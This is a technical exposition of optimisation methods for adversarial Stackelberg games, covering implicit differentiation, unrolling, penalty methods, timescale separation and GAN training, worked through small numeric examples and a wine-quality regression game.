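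The paper's claim of guaranteed global optimality is too strong. Wei and colleagues prove that any limit of their iterations satisfies the KKT conditions, and conclude that the limit must be a global minimum because there is no duality gap. But in the one-point example, (−1, 0) also satisfies the KKT conditions and is not a global minimum. If ρ = 10 and the method starts with t = (−1, 0) and c = 0, it converges to that point, where the error is 4. Nearly any other start would avoid this, since small vertical displacements grow from one iteration to the next. A user can also check whether the final result is a global minimum by using the eigenvalues of H + λI.

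Even a global minimum is exact only for the data used to compute it. Li and Liu study the error of the sphere method in *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, which Wei and colleagues summarise as bounding the estimation error under probabilistic models of the data.

### Which assumptions the method needs

NeurIPS called the 2020 paper's setting "fairly narrow" in its summary of the reviews. The later solvers are much faster but solve the same game.

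**Squared losses.** The attacker's squared loss gives a linear equation for the prediction. With the logistic loss that Brückner and Scheffer used for spam, the equation contains an exponential and has no such simple solution, so the distance each email moves remains an unknown in the problem. The sphere method also no longer applies if the defender adds the usual penalty on large weights, as Naveiro and Ríos Insua do in the wine game that they solve with gradient methods, because the penalty becomes a multiple of (1 + v)/(1 − v), which is not quadratic.

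With a **quadratic movement cost**, which grows with the squared distance the attacker moves, he spreads his changes over all features in proportion to their weights. If the cost depended on the absolute size of each change instead, he would alter only the feature with the largest weight, and his response could jump when another feature's weight became the largest. He must also be able to set the features to any real numbers. An actual email either contains a word or doesn't, so even the spam model is an approximation.

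The exact solution requires γ to be the same for every data point, and the defender must know both γ and the targets. If γ differed between data points, each prediction would have its own denominator, and no single change of variables of this kind would make them all linear. If γ were really 1 in the one-point example, the supposedly optimal α = 2 would lose 0.36, while the naive α = 1 would lose 0.25.

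**A linear model.** For a neural network with output f_α(β), the attacker's condition becomes:

β = x + ((z − f_α(β))/γ) ∇f_α(β),

where ∇f_α(β) is the gradient of the output with respect to the data. In a linear model, this gradient is α wherever the data point moves, so the condition reduces to one equation for one number. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the point moves. The condition generally has no closed-form solution and can have several solutions, some of which are not best responses. The derivation therefore fails at its first step, before the fraction or the sphere comes in.

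Brückner and Scheffer allow a nonlinear transformation of the data before the linear model, provided it is fixed in advance. A defender could therefore freeze every layer of a network except the last and use the frozen layers' outputs as features. The attacker's penalty would then have to depend on changes to those outputs rather than to the original data, and he would have to be able to produce any outputs he liked. An attacker who alters an image's pixels would generally meet neither condition.

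## Computing the defender's gradient through the attacker's response

When the defender's model is a neural network, the attacker's best response usually has no formula. The defender can still improve her weights step by step if she works out how his response shifts when she changes them slightly. The derivative of her objective that includes this shift is the *total gradient*, and most methods for large games compute or approximate it.

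### Differentiating the best response

Naveiro and Ríos Insua give an example that is simple enough to check every method by hand. In one coordinate, the utilities are:

u_A = −3(β − α)² and u_D = −7α − β².

The attacker does best by copying the defender, so β*(α) = α. The defender's utility is then −7α − α², which reaches its maximum of 12.25 at α = −3.5.

If she treats β as fixed, the slope of her utility in α is −7 everywhere. Following this slope, the *direct gradient*, she would lower α forever, and at α = −10 her utility would already be down to −30. The total gradient adds the effect of α on the attacker's choice:

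total gradient = ∂_α u_D + (dβ*/dα)ᵀ ∂_β u_D,

where ∂_α and ∂_β are the gradients with respect to α and β. In the example, dβ*/dα = 1 and ∂_β u_D = −2β, so the total gradient is −7 − 2α. It is −5 at α = −1 and zero at α = −3.5.

In some games the direct gradient is zero, so the whole gradient comes from the second term. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) call these "pure-response" games in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*. Data poisoning is one of them, because the poisoner's changes affect his utility only through the weights the developer trains.

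To find dβ*/dα without a formula for β*, the defender can use the fact that the slope of the attacker's utility is zero at his best response:

∂_β u_A(α, β*(α)) = 0.

This is true for every α, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to α is also zero:

M + H (dβ*/dα) = 0.

H is the Hessian of u_A in the attacker's m coordinates. M is the m × n matrix of mixed second derivatives, one for each pair of an attacker coordinate and a defender coordinate. If H is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that β* is differentiable near α, and the total gradient is:

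∂_α u_D − Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∂_β u_D.

In the example, H = −6 and M = 6, which gives dβ*/dα = 1 as before.

The defender can avoid computing all m × n entries of dβ*/dα by solving the linear system Hv = ∂_β u_D for a vector v and then computing Mᵀv. She needs only one such solve per gradient, however many weights she has. If a constraint holds one of the attacker's coordinates firmly at its limit, a small change in α doesn't move that coordinate, and she can drop it from the system.

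The inverse of H appears because curvature determines how far the attacker moves. The less his utility curves around his best choice, the further a small change in α can shift that choice. If his utility has no curvature in some direction, H has no inverse and the formula fails.

Solving the system directly takes a lot of computation. In the wine game, H has 35,893 rows and about 1.29 billion entries. Inverting a general m × m matrix takes on the order of m³ operations, and Naveiro gives this cubic growth as his reason for looking for another method. For an attacker who chooses a million numbers, H would have 10^12 entries and inverting it would take around 10^18 operations.

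### Solving the system without building the matrix

Several methods solve Hv = b, where b = ∂_β u_D, using only products of H with a vector. The product Hv is the rate at which the attacker's gradient changes as β moves in the direction v, so for a small number h:

Hv ≈ (∂_β u_A(β + hv) − ∂_β u_A(β))/h.

Automatic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks, computes the product exactly without storing H. It takes a small multiple of the time τ needed to evaluate the utility.

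The *conjugate gradient method* finds v with a series of these products. It minimises ½vᵀAv + bᵀv, where A = −H has only positive eigenvalues at a strict maximum of the attacker's utility. Each step needs one product and moves in a direction that doesn't undo the progress of earlier steps. Without rounding errors, the method takes at most as many steps as A has distinct eigenvalues.

Another option is to cut off the *Neumann series*, the matrix version of the geometric series:

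A⁻¹ = η(I + (I − ηA) + (I − ηA)² + …).

In the example, A = 6, so with η = 0.1 the series is 0.1 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …). Its partial sums are 0.1, 0.14 and 0.156, approaching 1/6. The series converges only if η is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of A. Users therefore have to set η carefully, as *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) points out.

The number of products the defender needs depends on the *condition number* κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of A. With the best η, each extra term of the series multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). For conjugate gradients, the standard bound has √κ in place of κ. If κ = 100, reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 345 terms of the series but fewer than 40 conjugate gradient steps. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues,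 2020) also ranks conjugate gradients as the most efficient of the methods it analyses.

For neural networks, κ can be much larger than 100, so a few steps may not be enough. In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) measured the relative error in the inverse on a linear regression with 100 data points and a growing number of weights. The table shows their results.

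| Method | 10 weights | 100 weights | 500 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix in place of H | 17% | 39% | 49% |
| Neumann series, 3 terms | 11% | 25% | 80% |
| Neumann series, 50 terms | 0.01% | 0.56% | 14% |
| Conjugate gradients, 3 steps | 0.11% | 7.5% | 30% |
| Conjugate gradients, 10 steps | 0.06% | 0.09% | 7.8% |
| KFAC | 0.76% | 0.76% | 0.76% |

With 500 weights and only 100 data points, the loss is flat in at least 400 directions, so its Hessian is not invertible. Liao and colleagues make it invertible by adding a tiny multiple of the identity. Approximating the resulting inverse with three terms of the Neumann series then does worse than ignoring the curvature.

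KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), the method they recommend, treats each layer of a network separately and approximates its curvature by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. Inverting the product only requires inverting the two factors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has 10^12 entries, while the two factors have two million in total. The regression test favors KFAC, because the curvature of a linear model with squared loss is exactly a Kronecker product of this form.

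Liao and colleagues also tried KFAC on real networks. In one experiment, an attacker poisons 3% of the training data for a classifier of handwritten digits or small photographs. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifier lost and how long the attack took to compute. The second column gives results for the earlier method of Lu, Kamath and Yu, which uses the Hessian. BOME is a penalty method that uses only first derivatives.

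| Classifier | Hessian | KFAC | BOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 2.78 in 0.7 hours | 5.40 in 0.4 hours | 2.22 in 0.4 hours |
| Small network, digits | 1.48 in 7.3 hours | 3.99 in 3.2 hours | 1.63 in 3.0 hours |
| Convolutional network, photographs | 2.04 in 21.5 hours | 3.44 in 6.2 hours | 2.15 in 5.9 hours |

KFAC produced the strongest attack each time, but a better gradient is not always worth the extra computation. In a second experiment, the attacker made small changes to images so that a classifier trained on them would learn little. The KFAC attack reduced one classifier's accuracy from 92% to 42% in 3.8 hours, while a simpler attack that doesn't use the bilevel formulation reduced it to 33% in under half an hour.

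Even a short Neumann series adds noticeable computing time. *AlignedHPO* (2026), which tunes the settings of a loss function during training, reports that an implicit gradient with five terms took 974 milliseconds. A "local" gradient, which doesn't estimate how a nearly converged response would shift, took 81 milliseconds.

### Unrolling the attacker's steps

Naveiro and Ríos Insua avoid the linear system by replacing the best response with the result of a fixed number of gradient steps. The attacker starts at β_0 = 0 and repeats:

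β_t = β_{t−1} + η ∂_β u_A(α, β_{t−1}), for t = 1, …, T.

The defender then differentiates u_D(α, β_T) through all T steps, which is called *unrolling*. Unrolling gives the exact gradient of a slightly different problem, in which the attacker stops after T steps.

With η = 0.1 and α = −1 in the example, the attacker moves to β_1 = −0.6 and then β_2 = −0.84, approaching −1. In general, β_2 = 0.84α. If he stops after two steps, the defender's gradient is −7 − 2 × 0.84 × (−0.84) ≈ −5.59, compared with the exact value of −5.

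The *backward method* computes this gradient in reverse order:

1. Run the attacker's T steps and store every β_t.
2. Set p = ∂_β u_D at β_T, and start the defender's gradient at ∂_α u_D.
3. Go through the steps from last to first. At each one, add ηMᵀp to the gradient and then replace p with (I + ηH)p, with M and H computed at the point where that step began.

The vector p, called the *adjoint*, measures how much a small change in β at that stage would alter the defender's final utility. In the example, p starts at 1.68 and the gradient at −7. The first pass adds 0.1 × 6 × 1.68 ≈ 1.01 to the gradient and reduces p to 0.4 × 1.68 ≈ 0.67. The second pass adds another 0.40, bringing the gradient to −5.59.

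Naveiro and Ríos Insua derive the backward method from optimal control. They imagine an attacker who moves continuously, with ∂_t β = ∂_β u_A. To the defender's utility they add an integral of a multiplier times the difference between the two sides of this equation, which is zero along his path. The derivative of the result contains dβ/dα at every moment, which would be expensive to compute. Integration by parts collects these terms, and a suitable multiplier makes them cancel. This multiplier is the adjoint, which satisfies dp/dt = −Hp and equals ∂_β u_D at the end. The gradient that remains is:

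∂_α u_D + ∫ Mᵀp dt.

The published algorithm gives the adjoint the opposite sign and evaluates the second derivatives at the end of each step instead of the beginning. In the example these derivatives are constant, so the result is the same. In other games, the gradient it computes can differ slightly from the exact derivative of the T steps.

The *forward method* carries the derivative J_t = dβ_t/dα along with the attacker's steps:

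J_t = J_{t−1} + η(M + H J_{t−1}), with J_0 = 0.

In the example, J_1 = 0.6 and J_2 = 0.84, so the gradient is again −7 + 1.68 × 0.84 ≈ −5.59. Each β_t can overwrite the previous one, so the computer doesn't have to store the path.

### When unrolling converges

Naveiro and Ríos Insua state that the attacker's steps converge to β* if, among other conditions, the product (β − β*) · ∂_β u_A is positive whenever β is not close to β*. This has the wrong sign for an attacker who maximises his utility, because it would mean that his gradient always points away from the best response. The example violates it too, since the product there is −6(β − α)². The condition should be:

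(β* − β) · ∂_β u_A > 0.

The printed condition would be correct if u_A were a cost that the attacker minimized by gradient descent. With the sign corrected, the condition also rules out games like Mirrlees's example, where the attacker can get stuck at the lower of two local maxima.

The number of steps needed again depends on the condition number κ. Grazzi and colleagues prove that if every step shrinks the distance to β* by at least a factor q < 1, the error in the unrolled gradient after T steps is at most a constant times T × q^T. If the attacker's cost is strongly convex, the best step size gives q = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). In the example, each step multiplies the distance to β* by 0.4, so 40 steps are more than enough. With κ = 100, q is 0.98, and 13% of the distance can remain after 100 steps.

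This is the same rate as for the Neumann series because, as Lorraine and colleagues explain, unrolling T steps from the attacker's best response gives the same derivative as the implicit formula with the first T terms of the series. In the example, the first two terms add up to 0.14, and multiplying by M = 6 gives 0.84, the same as J_2. The implicit gradient with two terms is −5.32, while the unrolled gradient is −5.59. They differ because the implicit gradient uses the true response β = −1 and the unrolled one uses −0.84.

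Implicit differentiation doesn't require gradient steps to converge, provided some other method finds the attacker's response. *Time Without Timesteps* (2026) tested this on a simulated ring of oscillators. The implicit and unrolled gradients agreed when the coupling was weak. With stronger coupling, the simple iteration no longer converged and the unrolled gradient was wrong by a factor of 83, but the implicit gradient, computed at a solution found by Newton's method, was still accurate to 0.04%.

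### Time and memory

The backward method takes time O(Tτ) because each step needs only a few gradients and Hessian-vector products, but it stores all T of the attacker's choices. According to Naveiro and Ríos Insua, the forward method stores only one state but takes time O(mTτ), because building the attacker's full Hessian takes m Hessian-vector products per step. In their tests, where both players had the same number of variables, the forward method's running time grew linearly with that number, while the backward method's barely changed.

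*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017), the paper that Naveiro and Ríos Insua adapted, avoids the factor of m by using only one matrix-vector product per leader variable at each step. The matrix J has n columns, and the computer can multiply H by each one without building H, which reduces the time to O(nTτ). For the wine game, that means 11 products per step instead of 35,893. Naveiro and Ríos Insua call the forward method impractical for this game and did not run it, but this version would probably take only around ten times as long as the backward method.

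The forward method also needs more memory than a single state, because J has m × n entries. In the wine game, J has about 395,000 entries, compared with 3.6 million numbers for a path of 100 steps, and a laptop can hold either. Memory becomes a problem when both players choose the weights of a large language model. With 8 billion weights at two bytes each, storing a path of 500 steps would take 8 terabytes. The forward method would be infeasible, because J would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries.

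*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that the backward method needs a large T for the steps to converge, but its memory use grows in proportion to T. One remedy is *checkpointing*, which stores only some of the states and recomputes the others as needed. For 100 steps, storing every tenth state and recomputing ten steps at a time takes memory for about 20 states and adds roughly one forward run.

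Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, instead run the steps in reverse to recover the earlier states. They store only the digits that rounding would destroy, which reduces memory use by a factor of 200 in one setting. Naveiro and Ríos Insua suggest a simpler version that stores no extra digits and accepts some numerical error.

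Implicit differentiation needs to store only the final state and a few vectors of the same length. In the test with 50 weakly coupled oscillators, the memory used by unrolling rose from 108 to 472 megabytes as the number of steps increased from 2 to 160. The implicit gradient used 169 megabytes for any number of steps.

### The wine experiment

Naveiro and Ríos Insua tested the backward method on the wine game, using a public dataset of 4,898 white wines with scores from 0 to 10. They trained on two thirds of the wines, so the attacker chooses 35,893 numbers and the defender chooses 11 weights. The attacker's loss multiplies the squared prediction by a factor c_d, so a larger c_d means he cares more about pushing predictions to zero. After training, he sees the weights and alters the remaining third of the wines in the same way.

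The attacker took 100 steps for each of the defender's 350 steps, and a full run took 131.6 seconds on a laptop processor. The paper reports 2.66 seconds per defender step, but these totals give 2.66 steps per second. Each step therefore took about 0.38 seconds, roughly a seventh of the reported time.

As c_d approached zero, the attacker left the data unchanged, and the game-theoretic model had the same error as ordinary ridge regression. As c_d increased, ridge regression's error grew, but the game-theoretic model's error stayed almost constant. Twenty runs from random starting weights all converged within 150 outer steps. These results assume that the defender knows c_d exactly and that the attacker behaves as modeled.

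The experiment shows that the method can handle tens of thousands of attacker variables, which was the paper's main aim. It doesn't test the method on a hard attacker problem, because the attacker's problem here splits into 3,263 small ones, one per wine, each with a closed-form solution.

The linear system for the implicit gradient is just as easy to solve. For weights w, each wine contributes the same 11 × 11 block, 2(I + c_d wwᵀ), to the Hessian of the attacker's cost. The defender's gradient with respect to each wine's indicators is a multiple of w, and this block multiplies w by the scalar 2(1 + c_d|w|²). One step of conjugate gradients therefore solves the system of 35,893 equations exactly. The experiment also doesn't test attackers with several locally best responses, because the attacker's cost is strongly convex.

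### Penalty methods that use only first derivatives

Hessian-vector products can still be slow or awkward to compute in a large model. Penalty methods replace them with a comparison between two attacker problems. They start from the constraint u_A(α, β) ≥ V(α), where V(α) is the highest utility the attacker can get against α. The defender chooses β as well as α but pays a penalty, with a large weight λ, for any utility the attacker loses:

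maximise u_D(α, β) − λ(V(α) − u_A(α, β)) over α and β.

Let β_λ be the best β in this problem for a given α. Because β_λ and β* are both maximisers, small changes in them have no first-order effect on the quantities they maximise. The gradient in α therefore needs no second derivatives:

∂_α u_D(α, β_λ) + λ(∂_α u_A(α, β_λ) − ∂_α u_A(α, β*)).

The defender in effect adds a small share of her own utility to the attacker's, lets him optimise again, and measures how much his gradient has changed. In the one-coordinate example, β_λ = 3λα/(1 + 3λ), and the gradient at α = −1 is −7 + 6λ/(1 + 3λ).

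| λ | β_λ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −5.5 |
| 10 | −0.968 | −5.065 |
| 100 | −0.997 | −5.007 |
| exact response | −1 | −5 |

A large λ makes the formula more accurate, but it also magnifies any error in the attacker's responses. If λ = 100 and the computed β* is off by 0.001, the gradient is off by 100 × 6 × 0.001 = 0.6, far more than the 0.007 error of the formula itself.

The guarantees for these methods count the gradient evaluations needed to find a point where the defender's total gradient has norm at most ε. They generally assume that the attacker minimises a strongly convex cost. In 2023, Kwon and colleagues gave a method that needs about 1/ε³ evaluations and conjectured that methods without Hessian-vector products might always be slower than those with them. *Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles* (Chen, Ma and Zhang,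 2023) disproved this with a method that needs about 1/ε² evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the rate of methods that use Hessian-vector products.

Their improvement comes from the step sizes. When λ is large, the penalised problem is sharply curved in β, so the steps in β must be small. But once β is at its best value for each α, the curvature in α depends on κ, not λ, so the defender can take much larger steps than the attacker.

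Poor conditioning increases the number of evaluations more than it does in zero-sum games. *On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Ji and Zhang, 2025) proves that first-order methods need at least on the order of κ^2.5/ε² evaluations in the worst case, whereas √κ/ε² is enough for zero-sum games, up to logarithmic factors. With κ = 100, κ^2.5 is 100,000 and √κ is 10. This lower bound is tight, up to logarithmic factors, if the attacker's cost is quadratic.

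The problem is much harder when gradients are noisy, as they are for a developer who trains on random batches of data. The penalty formula multiplies the difference between two gradients by λ, so it amplifies their noise. If both players' gradients are noisy, the method of Chen, Ma and Zhang needs about 1/ε⁶ evaluations. *An Ω(κ_y^8 ε^−6) Lower Bound for Stochastic NC-SC Bilevel Optimization with First-order Oracles* (Gu, Wu and Yang, 2026) proves that no method using only noisy gradients can improve on this power of ε. Methods that also have unbiased noisy Hessian-vector products can reduce this to about 1/ε⁴. For these methods, making ε ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many evaluations instead of a million times as many.

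The hard case in their proof depends on a small term in the follower's gradient, of order 1/κ, which noise easily masks. But the inverse Hessian multiplies this term by about κ, so it has a large effect on the leader's total gradient, and she has to average many samples to detect it.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Accuracy Gap in Stochastic First-Order Bilevel Optimization*, settled the dependence on κ and the noise in November 2026, up to logarithmic factors. An automated research system running on GPT-6 Astra did nearly all the work. With the other constants set to 1, the number of evaluations is about:

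κ^3.5/ε² + κ⁴σ_D²/ε⁴ + κ^11σ_A²/ε⁶,

where σ_D² and σ_A² are the variances of the noise in the leader's and follower's gradients. Doubling κ multiplies the first term by about 11 and the last by 2,048. The first term has κ^3.5 instead of κ^2.5 because it allows the follower's Hessian to vary from point to point, which it doesn't do for a quadratic cost. These are worst-case rates, and a particular game may be much easier.

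Their algorithm also improves the penalty formula by adding t times a linear approximation of the defender's utility at β* to the attacker's problem, rather than the whole utility. It then divides the resulting change in the attacker's gradient by t. When the attacker's utility is quadratic, this estimate has no bias. In the one-coordinate example, it gives exactly −5 at α = −1 for every t, although dividing by a small t still magnifies errors in the attacker's responses.

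Other recent work makes the methods simpler or more general. *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) updates both players together, without an inner loop or large batches, and still needs only on the order of κ^11/ε⁶ evaluations. In *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025), Niu, Wang and Ziani let k followers play a game among themselves after the leader commits. Their method takes slightly more than k²/ε⁶ evaluations. It assumes *strong monotonicity*, a version of strong convexity for games, which gives the followers a single, stable equilibrium.

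*Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization …* (2026) allows follower problems that have constraints and are convex but not strongly convex. Without noise, its method needs about 1/ε⁴ evaluations, but it finds only an approximate KKT point of a reformulated problem, which is a weaker result than a small total gradient. None of these guarantees covers a follower who trains a neural network with an ordinary nonconvex loss.

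### Comparing the methods

In the table, T is the number of gradient steps used to find the attacker's response, k is the number of Hessian-vector products in the linear solve, and τ is the time for one utility evaluation. The defender has n variables and the attacker has m. The times include the T attacker steps, and the memory column excludes the model and data.

| Method | Time for one gradient | Memory | Main assumptions |
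|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, exact inverse | (T + m)τ + m³ | m² | Accurate best response, invertible Hessian |
| Implicit, conjugate gradients | (T + k)τ | A few vectors of length m | As above; k grows with √κ |
| Implicit, Neumann series | (T + k)τ | A few vectors of length m | As above; small enough η; k grows with κ |
| Implicit, KFAC | Tτ plus the inversion of two small matrices per layer | Two small matrices per layer | Layered network whose curvature nearly factorises |
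| Unrolling, backward | Tτ | Tm | Attacker's steps converge within T |
| Unrolling, forward | mTτ in Naveiro and Ríos Insua; nTτ in Franceschi and colleagues | nm | As for backward; few defender variables |
| Penalty | About 2Tτ, for two attacker problems | A few vectors of length m | Strongly convex attacker cost, large λ, very accurate responses |

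## Where gradient learning settles, and how relative speed decides it

Even with accurate gradients, when two players learn at the same time, their choices can cycle forever or settle at a point that is not an equilibrium of the intended game. The outcome often depends on how fast the follower learns compared with the leader.

A small zero-sum game shows most of the possibilities. The leader picks a number α to minimise a loss f, and the follower picks β to maximise it:

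f(α, β) = −α²/2 + 2αβ − β²/2.

The slope in β is 2α − β, so the follower's best response is β = 2α. This response gives the leader a loss of 1.5α², which is smallest at α = 0. The Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore α = β = 0. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the follower stayed at β = 0 whatever the leader did, her loss would be −α²/2, and she could lower it by moving in either direction. She stays at zero only because the follower would respond to any move, raising her loss to 1.5α².

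### Conditions for a local equilibrium

In a large game nobody can check the whole value function, so algorithms look for a *local Stackelberg equilibrium*, where the follower cannot gain by a small change and the leader cannot gain by a small change once the follower has adjusted to it. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, and Jin and colleagues independently turned this idea into conditions on derivatives. The table gives sufficient conditions for a zero-sum game, with subscripts denoting second derivatives.

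| Kind of point | Slopes in α and β | Follower's curvature | Leader's curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary point | both zero | any | any |
| Local Nash equilibrium | both zero | f_ββ < 0 | f_αα > 0 |
| Local Stackelberg equilibrium | both zero | f_ββ < 0 | f_αα − f_αβ f_ββ⁻¹ f_βα > 0 |

If the players choose vectors, these curvatures are matrices, and "> 0" means all eigenvalues are positive. The last expression is the second derivative of the value function. In the example it is −1 + 4 = 3, so zero passes the Stackelberg test, but it fails the Nash test because f_αα = −1. In a zero-sum game, every local Nash equilibrium is also a local Stackelberg equilibrium.

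A leader's best commitment overall may fail all of these tests. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the leader's loss is f = 0.2αβ − cos β. At α = 0 the follower is indifferent between β = π and β = −π. If α rises slightly, he prefers π, and if it falls slightly, he prefers −π. Either way the leader's loss goes up, so α = 0 is her best choice. But with β at π, the slope of her loss in α is 0.2π, so a gradient learner would move away from α = 0. This problem does not arise in ordinary minimisation without constraints, where a smooth function's global minimum is always a stationary point.

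### Learning at different speeds

Suppose each player follows the slope of f in their own variable, and the follower learns τ times as fast as the leader. (The previous section used τ for computing time.) In continuous time, the example becomes:

dα/dt = α − 2β and dβ/dt = τ(2α − β).

The first α pushes the leader away from zero at rate 1, and the term −τβ pulls the follower back at rate τ. Play converges only if the pull is stronger, which requires τ > 1.

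At τ = 1 the two effects cancel, and the players move around a fixed oval. If α is positive and β is zero, the leader raises α to lower her loss, and the follower raises β to follow α. Once β exceeds α/2, the leader lowers α until it eventually becomes negative, and the follower lowers β in response. The same cycle then repeats with the signs reversed.

Computers take discrete steps, and each step overshoots the curve a little. At τ = 1, this overshoot turns the oval into an outward spiral for every step size. The table shows how the spiral's size changes over 100 steps when the leader's step size is 0.1.

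| τ | Continuous time | Size after 100 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | spirals outward | 23 |
| 1 | circles | 4.4 |
| 2 | spirals inward | 0.13 |
| 4 | spirals inward | 0.00005 |

A faster follower is not enough if the steps are too large. At τ = 2, the leader's step size has to be below 1/6.

Jin and colleagues point out that, for small steps, setting the learning rates this way is essentially equivalent to alternating one leader step with τ follower steps. The inner loop of 100 attacker steps in the wine experiment is therefore also a form of *timescale separation*, the general term for letting the follower learn faster.

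A leader who uses the total gradient doesn't need this advantage in the example. Her total gradient is:

(−α + 2β) + 2(2α − β) = 3α.

The follower's current choice no longer appears in the leader's update, which is now −3α. With a step size of 0.1, she covers 30% of the remaining distance to zero at every step. The follower then only has to track a choice that is approaching zero, so play converges at any τ in continuous time. Fiez and colleagues show that the same cancellation occurs near any local Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game, which is why the total gradient removes the rotation.

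### How much faster the follower has to be

Jin and colleagues proved that as τ goes to infinity, the points where plain gradient learning can settle in a zero-sum game are exactly the strict local Stackelberg equilibria, apart from degenerate points where the follower's curvature is zero in some direction. An infinite ratio can't be implemented, but Fiez and Ratliff (2020) showed in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that a finite one is enough. A sufficiently regular stationary point is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if there is a finite threshold τ* such that learning is stable there at every ratio above τ*. In the example, τ* = 1.

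They also proved that stable points of the wrong kind become unstable once τ is large enough. A second quadratic shows how:

f(α, β) = α² + 2αβ + β²/2.

With the minimiser as leader, zero is not an equilibrium, because at α = 0 the follower gets his lowest possible payoff by choosing β = 0. Plain gradient learning still converges to zero whenever τ is below 2. If the maximiser had to commit first, the minimiser would respond with α = −β, and the maximiser would get −β²/2, which is highest at β = 0. So when the intended follower learns too slowly, gradient learning settles at the equilibrium of the game in which he leads.

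The threshold depends on how sharply the follower's utility curves. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, study the family

f(α, β) = −Lα²/2 + Lαβ − μβ²/2.

Here the push on the leader has strength L and the pull on the follower has strength τμ. If the speed ratio τ is no greater than the condition number κ = L/μ, there are starting points from which the players don't converge at any step size. A ratio of 2κ is provably enough for convergence near any strict local Stackelberg equilibrium of a smooth zero-sum game. An earlier guarantee, which did not require the players to start nearby, used a ratio of order κ². For κ = 100, the two ratios are roughly 200 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

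Making τ larger than necessary wastes time. The follower's step size has an upper limit, so a larger τ requires slowing the leader down, and the number of steps grows in proportion to τ. At τ = 2κ, learning takes about as many steps as it would if the leader could run gradient descent directly on her value function.

These results are all local, and they require the follower's curvature to be strictly negative in every direction. A follower who trains a large neural network usually fails this condition, because many different weights fit the data equally well. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2020) reports that gradient algorithms often fail to converge to local Stackelberg equilibria in such degenerate cases. The guarantees therefore fit the wine forger, whose cost is strongly convex, much better than they fit data poisoning, where the follower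 is the developer.

### Games that are not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, the slope of the leader's loss in β is zero whenever the follower is at a best response. The second term of her total gradient then vanishes, leaving only the direct gradient. This is why plain gradient learning can stop at a Stackelberg equilibrium. In other games, the two gradients generally differ even when the follower is at a best response, and changing τ does not remove the difference.

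Fiez and colleagues illustrate the difference with von Stackelberg's original problem of two firms choosing how much to produce. The price is 100 minus total output, and the unit costs are 5 for the leader and 2 for the follower. Plain gradient learning converges to the Nash equilibrium, where the leader produces about 31 units and earns about 940, while the follower produces about 34 and earns about 1,133. If the leader uses the total gradient, it produces 46 units and the follower cuts back to 26. The leader's profit rises to 1,058 and the follower's falls to 676.

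Fiez and colleagues' convergence theorem for the total gradient covers noisy gradients. For every α, the follower's learning must lead to the same response from any start, and this response must change at a bounded rate as α changes. The ratio of the leader's learning rate to the follower's must tend to zero, and her value function must have one stable point that attracts her from any start. A local version drops the global requirements if both players start close enough to the equilibrium. In zero-sum games, learning then converges to a local Stackelberg equilibrium with probability one, provided the players' choices stay bounded. Fiez and colleagues warn that in other games the dynamics can also have periodic orbits or stable points that are not Stackelberg equilibria.

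### Experiments with generative adversarial networks

Much of this theory grew out of work on *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), a leading method for generating images in the late 2010s. One network, the generator, produces fake images, and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Researchers usually treat the generator as the leader. GAN training was well known to be unstable, and cycling was one suspected cause.

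Fiez and colleagues first tested a game in which the generator must reproduce the covariance of a dataset. Each player chose a square matrix with 9, 81 or 625 entries. Plain gradients cycled, while the total gradient converged in fewer iterations. In a second test, the data formed eight clusters arranged in a circle. Plain gradients cycled until the falling learning rates damped the cycling, and then seemed to settle at a Nash equilibrium. The total gradient quickly reached what looked like a Stackelberg equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium, and the generator performed well there.

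They also trained a generator of handwritten digits to show that the method can handle networks with millions of weights. They used a regularisation parameter of 5,000 to keep the inverse Hessian stable. A value that large probably makes the response term in the total gradient very small, so this run is weaker evidence about the total gradient than the small experiments are.

Timescale separation also helped in larger tests. On two standard collections of photographs, Fiez and Ratliff found that tuning the ratio of learning rates, together with other settings, significantly improved the generated images. But Li and colleagues got good images from GANs trained on digits and small photographs with equal learning rates, even though their theorem requires a ratio above κ in the worst case.

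One possible explanation is that the generator in a GAN is usually assumed to be able to match the data perfectly. In that case, the leader's own curvature at the equilibrium is zero, and nothing pushes her away from it. Removing −α²/2 from the first example has the same effect, and play then converges for every positive τ. Fiez and Ratliff prove a similar result for GANs with a common kind of penalty. A defender cannot count on this, because her own curvature at the equilibrium of her game against an attacker need not be zero.

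### A sliding-mode method

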